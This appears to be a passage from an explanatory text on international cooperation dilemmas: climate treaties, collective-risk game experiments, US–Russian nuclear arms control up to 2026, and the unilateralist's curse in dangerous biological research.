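The 2026 ozone hole was the largest in a decade, at about 27 million square kilometres, because of an unusually powerful polar vortex, the ring of winds around the pole. Paul Newman, who leads NASA's ozone research, said in ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) that it could have been 1–2 million square miles larger if chemical levels had been what they were in 2000. According to the same report, recovery is expected in the 2070s. The next *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's page on the assessment.

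The members later adopted the Kigali Amendment, which extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons. These chemicals replaced CFCs and don't destroy ozone, but they do warm the climate. By September 2025, 164 parties had ratified the amendment, which the WMO expects to prevent up to 0.5°C of warming by the end of the century. Even before the amendment, Barrett (2016) called the Montreal Protocol "the best climate agreement so far".

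### Kyoto

Some governments tried to cut greenhouse gases without waiting for a treaty. In 1988 a conference in Toronto called for global carbon dioxide emissions to fall by 20% by 2005. Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each promised to meet that target at home, but none did. Global emissions rose by 32% through 2004. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, blames the usual incentive to free-ride.

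European governments also tried making their restraint conditional. In 1992 the European Community offered to introduce a carbon and energy tax if other rich countries did the same. The others refused, and the Community dropped the idea. Before the Kyoto talks in 1997, the Europeans offered a 15% cut in emissions on similar terms. The others refused again, and Europe settled for 8%.

The Kyoto Protocol required industrialised countries to cut their emissions by about 5% on average in 2008–12. Barrett writes that a climate treaty has to get countries to join, get them to comply, and ask them for large cuts at the same time. He thinks Kyoto did none of these. The table compares some countries' emissions in 2005 with those in their base year, which was 1990 for most of them. It leaves out emissions from forests and land use.

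| Country | Kyoto limit | Emissions in 2005 | Distance from the limit (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | −7% | +16.3% | 23.3 above |
| Canada | −6% | +25.3% | 31.3 above |
| Japan | −6% | +6.9% | 12.9 above |
| Germany | −21% | −18.4% | 2.6 above |
| United Kingdom | −12.5% | −14.8% | 2.3 below |
| Russia | 0% | −28.7% | 28.7 below |
| Ukraine | 0% | −54.7% | 54.7 below |

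The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, partly because it feared its industries would move to countries without emissions limits. China and India joined, but the treaty didn't require them to cut anything. After their economies shrank, Russia and Ukraine were emitting far less than their limits allowed, and they could sell the surplus as permits. A country that bought these permits could comply without anyone reducing emissions.

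After the United States pulled out of the Kyoto Protocol, Canada and Japan insisted on generous credit for their forests as a condition of ratifying. The other members agreed, which kept both countries in but weakened the treaty. Canada's government then ratified it without adopting the policies it would need to comply. The next government gave up on the target, and Canada withdrew from the treaty in 2012.

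Barrett contrasts this with the World Trade Organization. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the organisation found that they broke its rules. It then allowed the European Union to retaliate, and the Europeans drew up tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a state that could decide the next presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start. The threat was credible because the Europeans were willing to carry it out, and the United States never considered giving up the benefits of membership.

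A climate treaty could threaten outsiders with trade restrictions, as the ozone treaty did. But making almost any product emits some greenhouse gases, and two identical products from the same country may have very different carbon footprints, depending, for example, on the source of the electricity used to make them. Barrett worries that restrictions harsh enough to force countries to join would lack credibility and legitimacy. He prefers separate agreements for individual gases and industries, each with the enforcement that suits it. The Kigali Amendment fits this advice well, since it covers one family of gases under a treaty that already had trade restrictions.

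### Paris

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country writes its own pledge. The members agreed to keep warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5°C, but nobody can force a country to pledge enough to meet those goals or to keep its pledge. In the same year, the Indian government said it meant to double coal production. Barrett told Inside Climate News that other countries "just pretty much shrugged".

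The United States joined the Paris Agreement in 2016, left in November 2020, returned in February 2021 and left again on 27 January 2026. It is the only country ever to withdraw. Iran, Libya and Yemen are the only other countries outside the agreement (The Independent, *Trump officially pulls US out of landmark Paris climate agreement*). President Biden's government had promised to cut American emissions by 61–66% by 2035 (AP, *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world*, 2026), but his successor didn't have to keep that promise.

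In January 2026 the United States also began to leave the 1992 UN climate convention, on which the Paris Agreement is based. Its exit is due in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). The United States sent no official delegation to COP31, the UN climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, in November. Countries at the conference failed to agree on a proposed pact, as Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports.

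No other country has followed the United States out of the agreement, not even Argentina, whose president is politically close to Donald Trump. André Corrêa do Lago, who presided over the previous year's conference, told reporters in Antalya that international cooperation had undeniably grown stronger, according to Meia Hora's *COP30 fortaleceu multilateralismo, diz Corrêa do Lago* (2026). Continued membership is some evidence that governments value the agreement, or at least their reputation. But a country that writes its own pledge has little to gain by leaving, so near-universal membership is a poor measure of how much governments are sacrificing for one another.

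Emissions are a better measure, and AP reports that they continue to rise each year. The research group Climate Action Tracker estimates that current policies will lead to 2.6°C of warming by the end of the century, and that the American withdrawal will add 0.1°C (The Brussels Times, *US leaves Paris climate agreement again, despite being world's 2nd largest emitter*, 2026).

CORE Econ is more hopeful about the longer run and suggests that the agreement could help countries learn what cuts cost, encourage innovation, and build enough trust to share the costs later. The falling cost of clean power may matter most. Renewables made up more than 90% of new generating capacity in 2025, according to The Independent. Where clean power is the cheapest option, a government can switch to it out of self-interest, much as rich countries could give up CFCs.

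### A danger line that everyone can see

In 2009 governments meeting in Copenhagen described 2°C of warming as a limit set by science. If crossing such a limit would bring disaster, fear of crossing it might persuade countries to cooperate without sanctions. Several research groups have tested this idea with games played for money.

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) describes the first of these experiments. Six players each received €40. In each of ten rounds, they could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, without talking to one another. If the fund reached €120 by the end, everyone kept whatever they hadn't contributed. If it fell short, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing those savings, depending on the version of the game. They didn't get their contributions back either way.

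The simplest way to reach the target was for each player to give €20 and keep €20. The alternative was to give nothing and take a chance.

| Chance of losing savings if the group fails | Kept if everyone gives €20 | Kept on average if nobody gives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | €20 | €4 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 |

Only half of the ten groups reached the target at a risk of 90%, and nearly all the groups failed at the lower risks. The failures at 10% weren't coordination failures, because players who cared only about their average winnings did better by taking the chance. At 50%, contributing and taking the chance had the same average payoff. The groups that failed at 90% lost money they could have kept. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* points out that many groups across the experiment missed the target by a small margin. Their members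 gave up money and still faced the risk.

Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, blames these failures mainly on the ban on talking. If the six players could sign a treaty to give €20 each and one refused, the refuser would expect to keep only €4 if the group failed, and so would pay up to €36 to prevent it. The other five could then put in €84 between them and leave the refuser to pay the other €36. They would keep €23.20 each and the refuser would keep €4. Signing would have left the refuser with €20, so no player gains by leaving the treaty.

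In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips costing 10 cents each and up to ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed paid each player in the group 5 cents. In the basic version, each player lost €15 if the group contributed fewer than 150 chips. Players could communicate before choosing their contributions by each proposing a group target and pledging an amount, but neither was binding.

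Suppose the other nine players give 15 chips each. A player who also gives 15 spends €6 and brings the total to exactly 150. Giving 14 would save €1 but lose €15, so it pays to contribute if the others do. If the others give nothing, one player can't reach 150 alone, so it pays to give nothing. This is a trust game, and players can solve it by agreeing on a target, because each then has a selfish reason to do their part.

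In another version, a computerised spinning wheel picked the threshold after everyone had contributed, and any number from 100 to 200 was equally likely. Each extra chip above 100 lowered the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which was worth 15 cents to each player (1% of €15). The chip also paid each player 5 cents. An expensive chip therefore brought its buyer 20 cents for €1, although it brought the ten players €2 in total. The uncertain threshold turned the trust game back into a prisoner's dilemma, in which everybody wanted the others to buy expensive chips but would rather not buy any themselves.

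The researchers also tried an uncertain loss of between €10 and €20. That shouldn't matter much, because even €10 is more than the €6 it costs to do one's part. The average group totals for each version, in chips, were as follows.

| What was uncertain | Proposed target | Total pledged | Total contributed | Groups that avoided the loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
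| Size of the loss | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Players who didn't know the threshold proposed and pledged more than those who did, but contributed about half as much. Sixteen of their 20 groups contributed too little to have any chance of avoiding the loss. The other four had at most a 20% chance, and all of them lost when the wheel was spun. Cooperation was fragile even when players knew the threshold. In each of the two groups that failed, a single player had given far less than they had pledged.

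Better science could in principle solve the problem by narrowing the range. If players know that the threshold is between 145 and 155, each chip in that range lowers the risk by ten percentage points, and an expensive one is worth €1.55 to its buyer. If the range is 140 to 160, an expensive chip is worth only 80 cents, which is less than it costs. A later experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg fits these calculations fairly well. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports that 40% of groups avoided the loss with the narrower range and none did with the wider one.

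Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether a warning halfway through a game could help groups avoid a catastrophe. They had 240 people at an Australian university play ten rounds in groups of six. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. In the sixth round, some of the uncertain groups learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132. Only the narrower warning encouraged cooperation, and even that didn't reliably prevent the catastrophe.

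Climate scientists can't come close to locating thresholds that precisely. Barrett and Dannenberg cite a well-known estimate that puts the threshold for losing the large polar ice sheets somewhere between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air. That range is proportionally more than three times as wide as the range of 140 to 160 chips, with which every group in the later experiment failed.

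### From students to states

Real climate talks have followed a similar pattern, with ambitious goals, pledges too small to meet them, and doubts about whether countries will keep even those. But the resemblance doesn't prove that uncertainty about the threshold is the cause. Governments also face pressure from voters and oil companies, and most of the harm from their emissions will come long after they have left office, whereas a student in Magdeburg who caused a disaster lost about €15 the same day.

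The sums were small, and the players were anonymous students who started with equal amounts of money. People may be more careless or more generous with €15 than a government would be with its country's survival. States also differ enormously in wealth. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment in which the software first made three poor players give as much as possible and three rich players give nothing. When the players were free to choose, the rich still gave much less. Groups that could exchange pledges did better, because the rich could signal that they would make up for the poor players' smaller means.

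Milinski accepts that climate talks are much more complex than his games, but he believes the games capture the basic interaction. In the Max Planck Society's *A winning formula for climate change conferences?*, he warns that dismissing the results could be "a huge mistake". The failures deserve some weight because the students had a fairly easy task. The Magdeburg groups had only ten students each, all with the same instructions and able to see one another's pledges, but they still failed every time when they didn't know the threshold.

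On the other hand, states have tools that the students lacked. They can restrict trade, pay poorer countries to join, or invest in cheaper substitutes, as they did to protect the ozone layer. But states also have to agree among themselves on whether a threshold exists and what range it might lie in, which the experimenters simply told the students.

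## The nuclear arms race

A country that disarms alone may lose its independence, while one that cuts its emissions alone loses some money. But if a country arms, its neighbours may think it is preparing to attack them. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978), the standard account of this problem, defines the security dilemma as the fact that many of the ways a state makes itself safer make other states less safe.

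Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy strong enough to protect its shipping, but the same navy could seize German colonies and cut off German trade. When Germany built its own fleet, the British foreign secretary complained that a superior German fleet would let Germany conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis thinks the British were right that the German fleet was meant for use against them, but that they overlooked how much Germany had to fear from the British one.

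Jervis starts from a trust game in which every state's first choice is for all of them to disarm, but fear can still keep them armed. A state may trust a neighbour's current government but not its successors, and it will be warier the more it could lose if its trust is misplaced. Sometimes officials don't even consider cooperating. A 1903 British army memo on railways near the Persian–Afghan border discussed what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, but never mentioned the possibility that neither would.

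### Attack, defence and telling them apart

According to Jervis, the strength of the dilemma depends partly on whether attack or defence has the advantage. Suppose a country spends an extra 100 on its forces, and its rival can restore its own security by spending 50. The first country then responds with 25, the rival with 12.5, and the race dies out after about 200 of combined extra spending. If it instead takes 120 to offset 100, the increases grow from 100 to 120 to 144 and so on.

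When attackers have the advantage, states are also more tempted to strike first in a crisis. In 1914 Europe's leaders hurried to mobilise because they believed that whoever moved first could win quickly. In fact, trenches and machine guns gave the defender an enormous advantage. Jervis argues that if the leaders had known this, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory.

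The other variable is whether a state can tell its neighbour's defensive weapons from offensive ones. A fort can't be used to invade another country, but most weapons are harder to classify. Anti-aircraft missiles look defensive, yet Egypt couldn't have attacked Israel in 1973 without them. Jervis combines the two variables into four possible worlds, each with a nuclear version.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
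| --- | --- | --- |
| Weapons look alike | Most dangerous. Each side has vulnerable missiles aimed at the other's missiles. | The dilemma is milder. Each side has well-protected land missiles with one warhead apiece. |
| Weapons can be told apart | A state can arm without threatening others, but aggression may pay. Each side relies on submarines that the other can find. | Safest. Each side relies on submarines that the other can't find. |

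Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, is less optimistic about defensive advantage. When defensive forces are the most effective choice, aggressive states choose them too, so a peaceful state has to make large concessions to convince others of its good intentions.

Nuclear weapons reverse the usual meaning of offence and defence. No country can protect its cities from a large nuclear attack, so nuclear powers rely on deterrence, the threat to destroy the attacker in return. This requires a second-strike capability, meaning enough weapons to retaliate after absorbing an attack. Because using a missile aimed at a city makes sense only as revenge, such a missile is defensive. A shield over a country's own cities is offensive, since it works much better if that country strikes first. For example, a shield that can stop 90 missiles is nearly useless against an untouched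 arsenal of 1,000, but if its owner strikes first and leaves the enemy with 100, only 10 get through.

Jervis saw missile submarines as the way out of the arms race, since they were hard to find and their missiles were probably too inaccurate to destroy the other side's silos. Each country could build as many as it liked without forcing the other to respond. Submarine missiles have since become accurate enough to threaten silos, so the submarines are less clearly defensive now than they were in 1978.

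### Schelling's burglar

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling asked whether fear alone could start a war that neither side wanted. In his example, a householder with a gun meets an armed burglar downstairs. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects to be shot.

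In Schelling's version, from *The strategy of conflict* (1980; first published 1960), each side gets 1 if nobody attacks and 0 if both do. A lone attacker gets 0.5 and its victim −0.5. Each side also has some known chance of attacking even when it shouldn't, through madness, error or a secret liking for war. If the other side's chance is P, attacking yields 0.5(1 − P) and waiting yields (1 − P) − 0.5P.

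| Chance that the other side attacks anyway | Payoff from attacking | Payoff from waiting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Above 50%, a calculating government attacks. Its rival can work this out and attacks as well, so war becomes certain. Below 50%, both wait, and their fear of each other's fear adds nothing to the original danger. Suspicions between calculating players therefore don't multiply the way Schelling had expected.

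Each side's fear of attack increases the other's if people act from nerves instead of calculation. Suppose each side's chance of attacking is 2% plus half of what it believes the other's chance to be. As the sides react to each other, both chances rise to 4%. If each side adds nine-tenths instead of half, both chances rise to 20%.

In the calculating version, if a successful surprise attack were worth 0.9 instead of 0.5, and its victim lost 0.9, a 10% chance of an irrational attack would be enough to start the war. Schelling concluded that a government may gain by making itself visibly worse at surprise attacks, or even by paying for its enemy's warning system. He compared this to two distrustful business partners who each put a padlock on their vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (2005), a reprint of a 1960 essay,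 he adds that cooperating with an enemy in this way can be part of a sound military policy.

So having fewer weapons isn't always safer. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and each attacking missile has a 50% chance of destroying the missile it targets. The table shows how many of the country's missiles survive if the attacker fires all of its own.

| Missiles on each side | Survivors | Survivors if the attacker has hidden another 200 |
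| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 100 | 50 |
| 400 | 200 | 150 |
| 800 | 400 | 350 |

The lower the limit on missiles, the better verification has to be. If one side secretly keeps 200 missiles over the limit, that breaks deterrence when each side is allowed 200, but not when each is allowed 400. With a limit of zero, a single hidden bomb would give its owner a nuclear monopoly.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States faced that last problem in 1946, when it had about nine atomic bombs and no other country had any. A committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power agency, doubted that inspectors alone could police a ban, because much of the work of making fuel for a power station is the same as the work of making a bomb. The committee proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant.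 Any national uranium plant would then be an obvious violation, whatever its owner said it was for. In Jervis's terms, the scheme would have made offensive and defensive activity look different.

Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He had added a provision that violators would face swift punishment, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and give up those it had, but only in stages, after the control system was working.

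Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first sign a ban on making or using atomic weapons and destroy their existing ones within three months. Arrangements for checking compliance would come afterwards, and the veto would stay. In 1947 the Soviet Union offered periodic inspection of declared plants, but still refused international ownership.

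Each side wanted the other to take its risk first. The American plan required Soviet leaders to open their country to foreigners while the United States still had its bombs. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first, when they would have had no way of knowing whether anyone was secretly building new ones. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not proceed without Soviet consent.

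It isn't clear that a better sequence would have saved the plan. Stalin had ordered a crash bomb programme in August 1945 and had little reason to stop it while only his rival had the weapon. The Americans went on making bombs during the talks and tested two in the Pacific in July 1946. Acheson thought Baruch's language about punishment added nothing useful and made a Soviet refusal almost certain. So the failure may have been a trust game in which neither side trusted the other, or a prisoner's dilemma in which at least one side would have cheated even if it trusted the other. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

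### From two bombs to 70,000, and part of the way back

The following figures leave out retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. The American numbers up to 1986 are official, and the others are outside estimates.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union or Russia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1945 | 2 | 0 |
| 1950 | 300 | 5 |
| 1960 | 18,600 | 1,600 |
| 1967 | 31,300 | 8,300 |
| 1986 | 23,300 | 40,200 |
| 2026 | 3,600 | 4,400 |

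In 2026, the United States had about 1,700 warheads deployed and 1,930 in reserve, according to The Washington Times (2026). The world's total, including retired warheads, fell from a peak of about 70,000 in 1986 to 12,187 in January 2026, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026). But the number available for use rose by about 130 during 2025, to 9,745. The total is still falling only because countries are scrapping old warheads faster than they are adding new ones.

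Six agreements set most of the limits between the two largest powers.

| Agreement | What it limited | How the parties checked | What became of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partial Test Ban (1963) | No nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space or under water | Air sampling, seismographs and satellites | Still in force |
| SALT I (1972) | Froze the number of long-range missile launchers on land and capped those at sea | Satellites, which each side promised not to obstruct | Expired in 1977 |
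| ABM Treaty (1972) | Two missile-defence sites each, later one, with up to 100 interceptors per site | Satellites | The United States left in 2002 |
| INF (1987) | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | Inspectors at bases, at the destruction of missiles and outside one factory in each country | The United States left in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating |
| START I (1991) | 6,000 warheads each, on 1,600 missiles and bombers | Inspections, exchanges of data and shared signals from missile tests | Expired in 2009 |
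| New START (2010) | 1,550 deployed warheads each, on 700 missiles and bombers | Up to 18 inspections a year and exchanges of data | Expired in February 2026 |

The American and Soviet governments mostly limited the weapons and tests they could check. The 1963 test ban left out underground tests because seismographs couldn't always distinguish a small explosion from an earthquake, and the two sides couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow. The Americans wanted seven a year, while the Soviets would accept two or three. SALT I limited launchers because satellite photographs showed missile silos but not how many warheads each missile carried.

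Both countries then put several warheads on each missile. In the earlier example with 200 missiles a side, three warheads per missile would let an attacker fire three times at every target, leaving 25 surviving missiles instead of 100. SALT I had limited missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, and the added warheads made a first strike more tempting. SALT II, signed in 1979, would have limited missiles with multiple warheads. The United States never ratified it, but both sides largely kept to its limits until 1986.

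The INF treaty was easier to check than a numerical limit would have been, because finding even one banned missile would have proved a breach. The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles. Mikhail Gorbachev accepted the kind of intrusive inspection that earlier Soviet leaders had refused, and he agreed to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the Americans. That was the sort of major concession that Montgomery thinks a peaceful state has to make.

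Unilateral restraint also worked once. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. The two countries removed thousands of warheads from service without a treaty or inspections. Either side could risk acting first because its long-range missiles would still have deterred the other side if the other had cheated.

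No court enforced any of these agreements. If one side broke an agreement, the other would be free to build again. With only two parties, neither could expect to break the agreement and still benefit from the other's restraint, as a country outside a climate treaty can benefit from its members' emissions cuts. That threat does not deter a country that would rather be free of the limits even if its rival is too. The United States left the ABM Treaty because it wanted missile defences, and Russia objected but could not make it stay.

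### What governs the arsenals now

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia with no binding limits for the first time in more than half a century. Inspections had ended in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and in 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation while promising to respect the limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). In its last declaration under the treaty, in 2023, the United States reported 1,419 deployed warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons*.

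In September 2025 Putin offered to keep New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same. Donald Trump never formally replied. The Independent's *The last US-Russia nuclear pact expires* quotes the Russian foreign ministry's declaration, on the eve of the expiry, that both sides were free to choose their next steps. Russian officials then said that their country would stay within the limits as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). In their podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026), Jeffrey Lewis and Aaron Stein discuss a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, a period that ended in August.

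So the arsenals now depend on informal, conditional restraint, as in the trust game, but neither country can properly check that the other is holding back. Each can still count silos and submarines by satellite, but it can no longer send inspectors to count the warheads on a missile, as New START allowed. Both countries have spare warheads and room for them on existing missiles. Mackenzie Knight-Boyle of the Federation of American Scientists warns in NDTV's *US And Russia Enter Uncertain Era As Key Nuclear Pact Expires* that each may add hundreds "out of fear that the other is doing so".

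The governments are still talking. American and Russian commanders agreed to restore a high-level military link on the day New START expired. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no date for it and made no arms-control commitments. Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply with their decisions, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The three leaders also repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Their governments, along with Britain and France, had already endorsed those words in the White House's *P5 statement on preventing nuclear war and avoiding arms races* (2022). Seven weeks after that statement, Russia invaded Ukraine and went on to make nuclear threats.

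### A third large arsenal

China is on course for about 1,000 warheads by 2030, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections*. Thomas DiNanno, the American official responsible for arms control, argued there that a treaty with only one nuclear power no longer made sense. China replies that asking it to join disarmament talks would be unfair because its arsenal is far smaller than the American and Russian ones. Russia wants Britain and France included if China is. Each demand is reasonable from the perspective of the country making it, but together they have prevented even a two-country deal.

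A third power can also leave an arms race with no stopping point. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the Kremlin strongly desires numerical parity with the United States. Suppose the United States decided it needed as many warheads as Russia and China combined. If Russia had 1,500 and China 1,000, the United States would want 2,500. Russia would then want 2,500 too, so the United States would want 3,500. As long as China has any warheads, no pair of numbers can satisfy both the United States and Russia.

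The problem is much smaller if each government cares only whether enough of its weapons would survive an attack. In the earlier example, 200 missiles left 100 survivors against one rival of equal size. If two such rivals attacked together, only 50 would survive, so each country would need 400 to keep 100, and the race would stop there. If the missiles were on submarines that nobody could find, a new rival would hardly change the number needed. Much therefore depends on whether leaders see large arsenals as necessary for prestige and bargaining. Jervis thought that believing in such an advantage could create it, since a government that thinks it is ahead may stand firmer in a crisis.

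China may also have more to fear from inspection than the other two. A country with thousands of warheads loses little by revealing where some of them are, but a small force may survive an attack only because its enemy can't find it.

### Deterrence or luck

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. On one reading, this is the stable equilibrium that deterrence theory predicts. The Soviet Union and the United States quarrelled over Berlin, Cuba and much else for four decades without fighting each other openly, which was rare for rival great powers. Once both sides could retaliate, neither could gain by attacking, and each could ignore most of what the other built. Other causes may have contributed, including the memory of two world wars. Nuclear weapons also did not deter every attack on their owners. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, and Argentina seized the Falklands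 from Britain in 1982.

On the other reading, the two sides stumbled into a race neither wanted and survived it partly by luck. In October 1962 American ships dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine near Cuba without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts its captain wanted to fire, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In November 1979 a training tape made American warning screens show a massive Soviet attack. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm on little evidence.

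A defender of deterrence can answer that people caught each of these errors. In the training tape incident, other sensors soon showed that nothing was coming, which is how a sound system should work. Petrov's case is more worrying because so much depended on one man's judgement, although his superiors would still have had to decide whether to launch.

The long peace is weaker evidence of low risk than it seems. The world has had two nuclear rivals for about 77 years. If the chance of nuclear war had been the same every year, these would be the odds of getting through that period without one.

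| Chance of nuclear war each year | Chance of 77 years without one |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 93% |
| 1% | 46% |
| 3% | 10% |
| 5% | 2% |

The decades without nuclear war make a yearly risk of 5% hard to believe. But if the risk were 1% a year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war so far would have been close to even, and the chance of one over a century would be 63%. Near-misses are therefore worth studying carefully, though historians can't say how close any of them came to war.

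A nuclear war might not be an existential catastrophe. Smoke from burning cities could ruin harvests around the world for years, but researchers disagree about how badly, and some people would probably survive to rebuild. Ord put the existential risk from nuclear war at about one in 1,000 over the next hundred years.

The two readings partly explain different things. Deterrence may explain why neither side attacked, but not why they needed 63,000 warheads between them. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) reports that no other nuclear state sees a need for more than a few hundred. Washington and Moscow later got rid of most of theirs without either being attacked. The extra weapons look like the result of a coordination failure, or at least of an expensive misunderstanding. Around 1960 many Americans feared a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour,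 when the Soviets had only a handful of long-range missiles ready to fire. Rivalry between military services and pressure from arms makers also pushed the numbers up, so mutual fear doesn't fully explain the build-up.

Deterrence also relies on the danger that the luck reading emphasises. Nobody believes a government that threatens to destroy itself over a distant city. Schelling's answer was brinkmanship, deliberately creating a risk of war that neither side fully controls so that the other backs down first. He compared it to standing roped to one's opponent on a slope that gets steeper towards a chasm. A crisis that carries a 1% risk of war each week may well force a concession within a month, but if it lasted a year, the chance of war would reach 41%. A government that wins several such contests may credit its own resolve, although the method works only because each contest could have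 ended in disaster.

About 2,100–2,200 warheads are on high alert, according to SIPRI's *World nuclear forces*. Taking them off alert would give officers like Petrov more time to recognise a false alarm. But under Schelling's model, each side might hurry to make its missiles ready again in a crisis, and whichever finished first would have a reason to strike. Submarines at sea largely avoid this trade-off, because a government that knows they will survive can wait to find out whether the alarm is real.

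## Dangerous biological research and weapons

Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and making the fuel for a bomb takes an industrial plant that is hard to hide. Making a new germ takes only a laboratory, and if the germ escapes it can multiply and spread. Suppose 50 laboratories could each make an organism capable of killing most of humanity. If 49 refuse and one goes ahead, everyone faces much the same danger as if all 50 had gone ahead. A country that cuts its emissions slows global warming slightly even if its neighbours do nothing, but the 49 laboratories that refuse barely reduce the danger to anyone, including their own staff.

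A laboratory that does dangerous research may have good intentions. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine a group of people who all want what is best for everyone. Each can take some step alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery, and each judges independently whether it would do more good than harm. Some will be too pessimistic and others too optimistic. The unilateralist's curse is that if the step is in fact harmful, one optimist is enough for it to be taken, however cautious the others are.

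If each of N people has a probability p of wrongly approving a harmful step, the chance that all of them reject it is (1 − p)^N. The chance that somebody takes it is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^N.

| People able to take the step | Each wrongly approves with probability 1% | Each wrongly approves with probability 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 25 | 22% | 72% |
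| 50 | 39% | 92% |

If 50 scientists could each take a harmful step, and each would wrongly decide to do so one time in 20, the chance that at least one would take it is about 92%. If half of them gave up the ability to take it, the chance would still be 72%. These figures assume that their errors are independent, which usually overstates the risk. Scientists who read the same papers tend to make the same mistakes, and if all 50 always judged alike, the chance would be 5%.

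Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits from England in 1859, thinking they could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits and hadn't, but Austin's multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland.

### Deferring to the group

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity as a remedy. People who could act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel out the unilateralist's curse. One way to do this is to share their evidence and try to reach agreement. But a scientist may not know who else has made the same discovery, and telling others about it may spread the dangerous information.

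She can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone. Suppose a step is as likely to be safe as harmful, and each scientist judges it correctly 95% of the time. If she thinks it is safe, there is a 95% chance she is right. But her decision affects the outcome only if everyone else has decided against the step, since otherwise it will happen anyway. If one equally good judge has rejected it, the two opinions cancel out and the chance that it is safe falls to 50%. If two have rejected it, the chance is 5%. Before going ahead, she should therefore ask whether she would still approve if she knew everyone else had said no.

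A scientist can also keep her own opinion but let the group decide, by obeying a law, holding a vote or imagining how a vote would go. Suppose ten scientists each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly approving a harmful step. If any of them can act alone, the chance that at least one will approve it is about 40%. Requiring a majority lowers that to about three in a million, and even a rule that only the tallest scientist may decide lowers it to 5%. Laws are more practical than such rules, but they can recreate the problem among countries. If each government decides for itself whether to allow an experiment, it can go ahead even if only the most optimistic government approves.

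Deferring to the group can also block good actions. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American history of the Vietnam War. Most people with access presumably thought leaking them was wrong, so the principle seems to imply that he should have kept quiet. Bostrom and colleagues admit it's unclear whether following their principle would have made history go better, because dissenters brought about much of what people now see as progress. An online essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, makes this concession central to its case against them.

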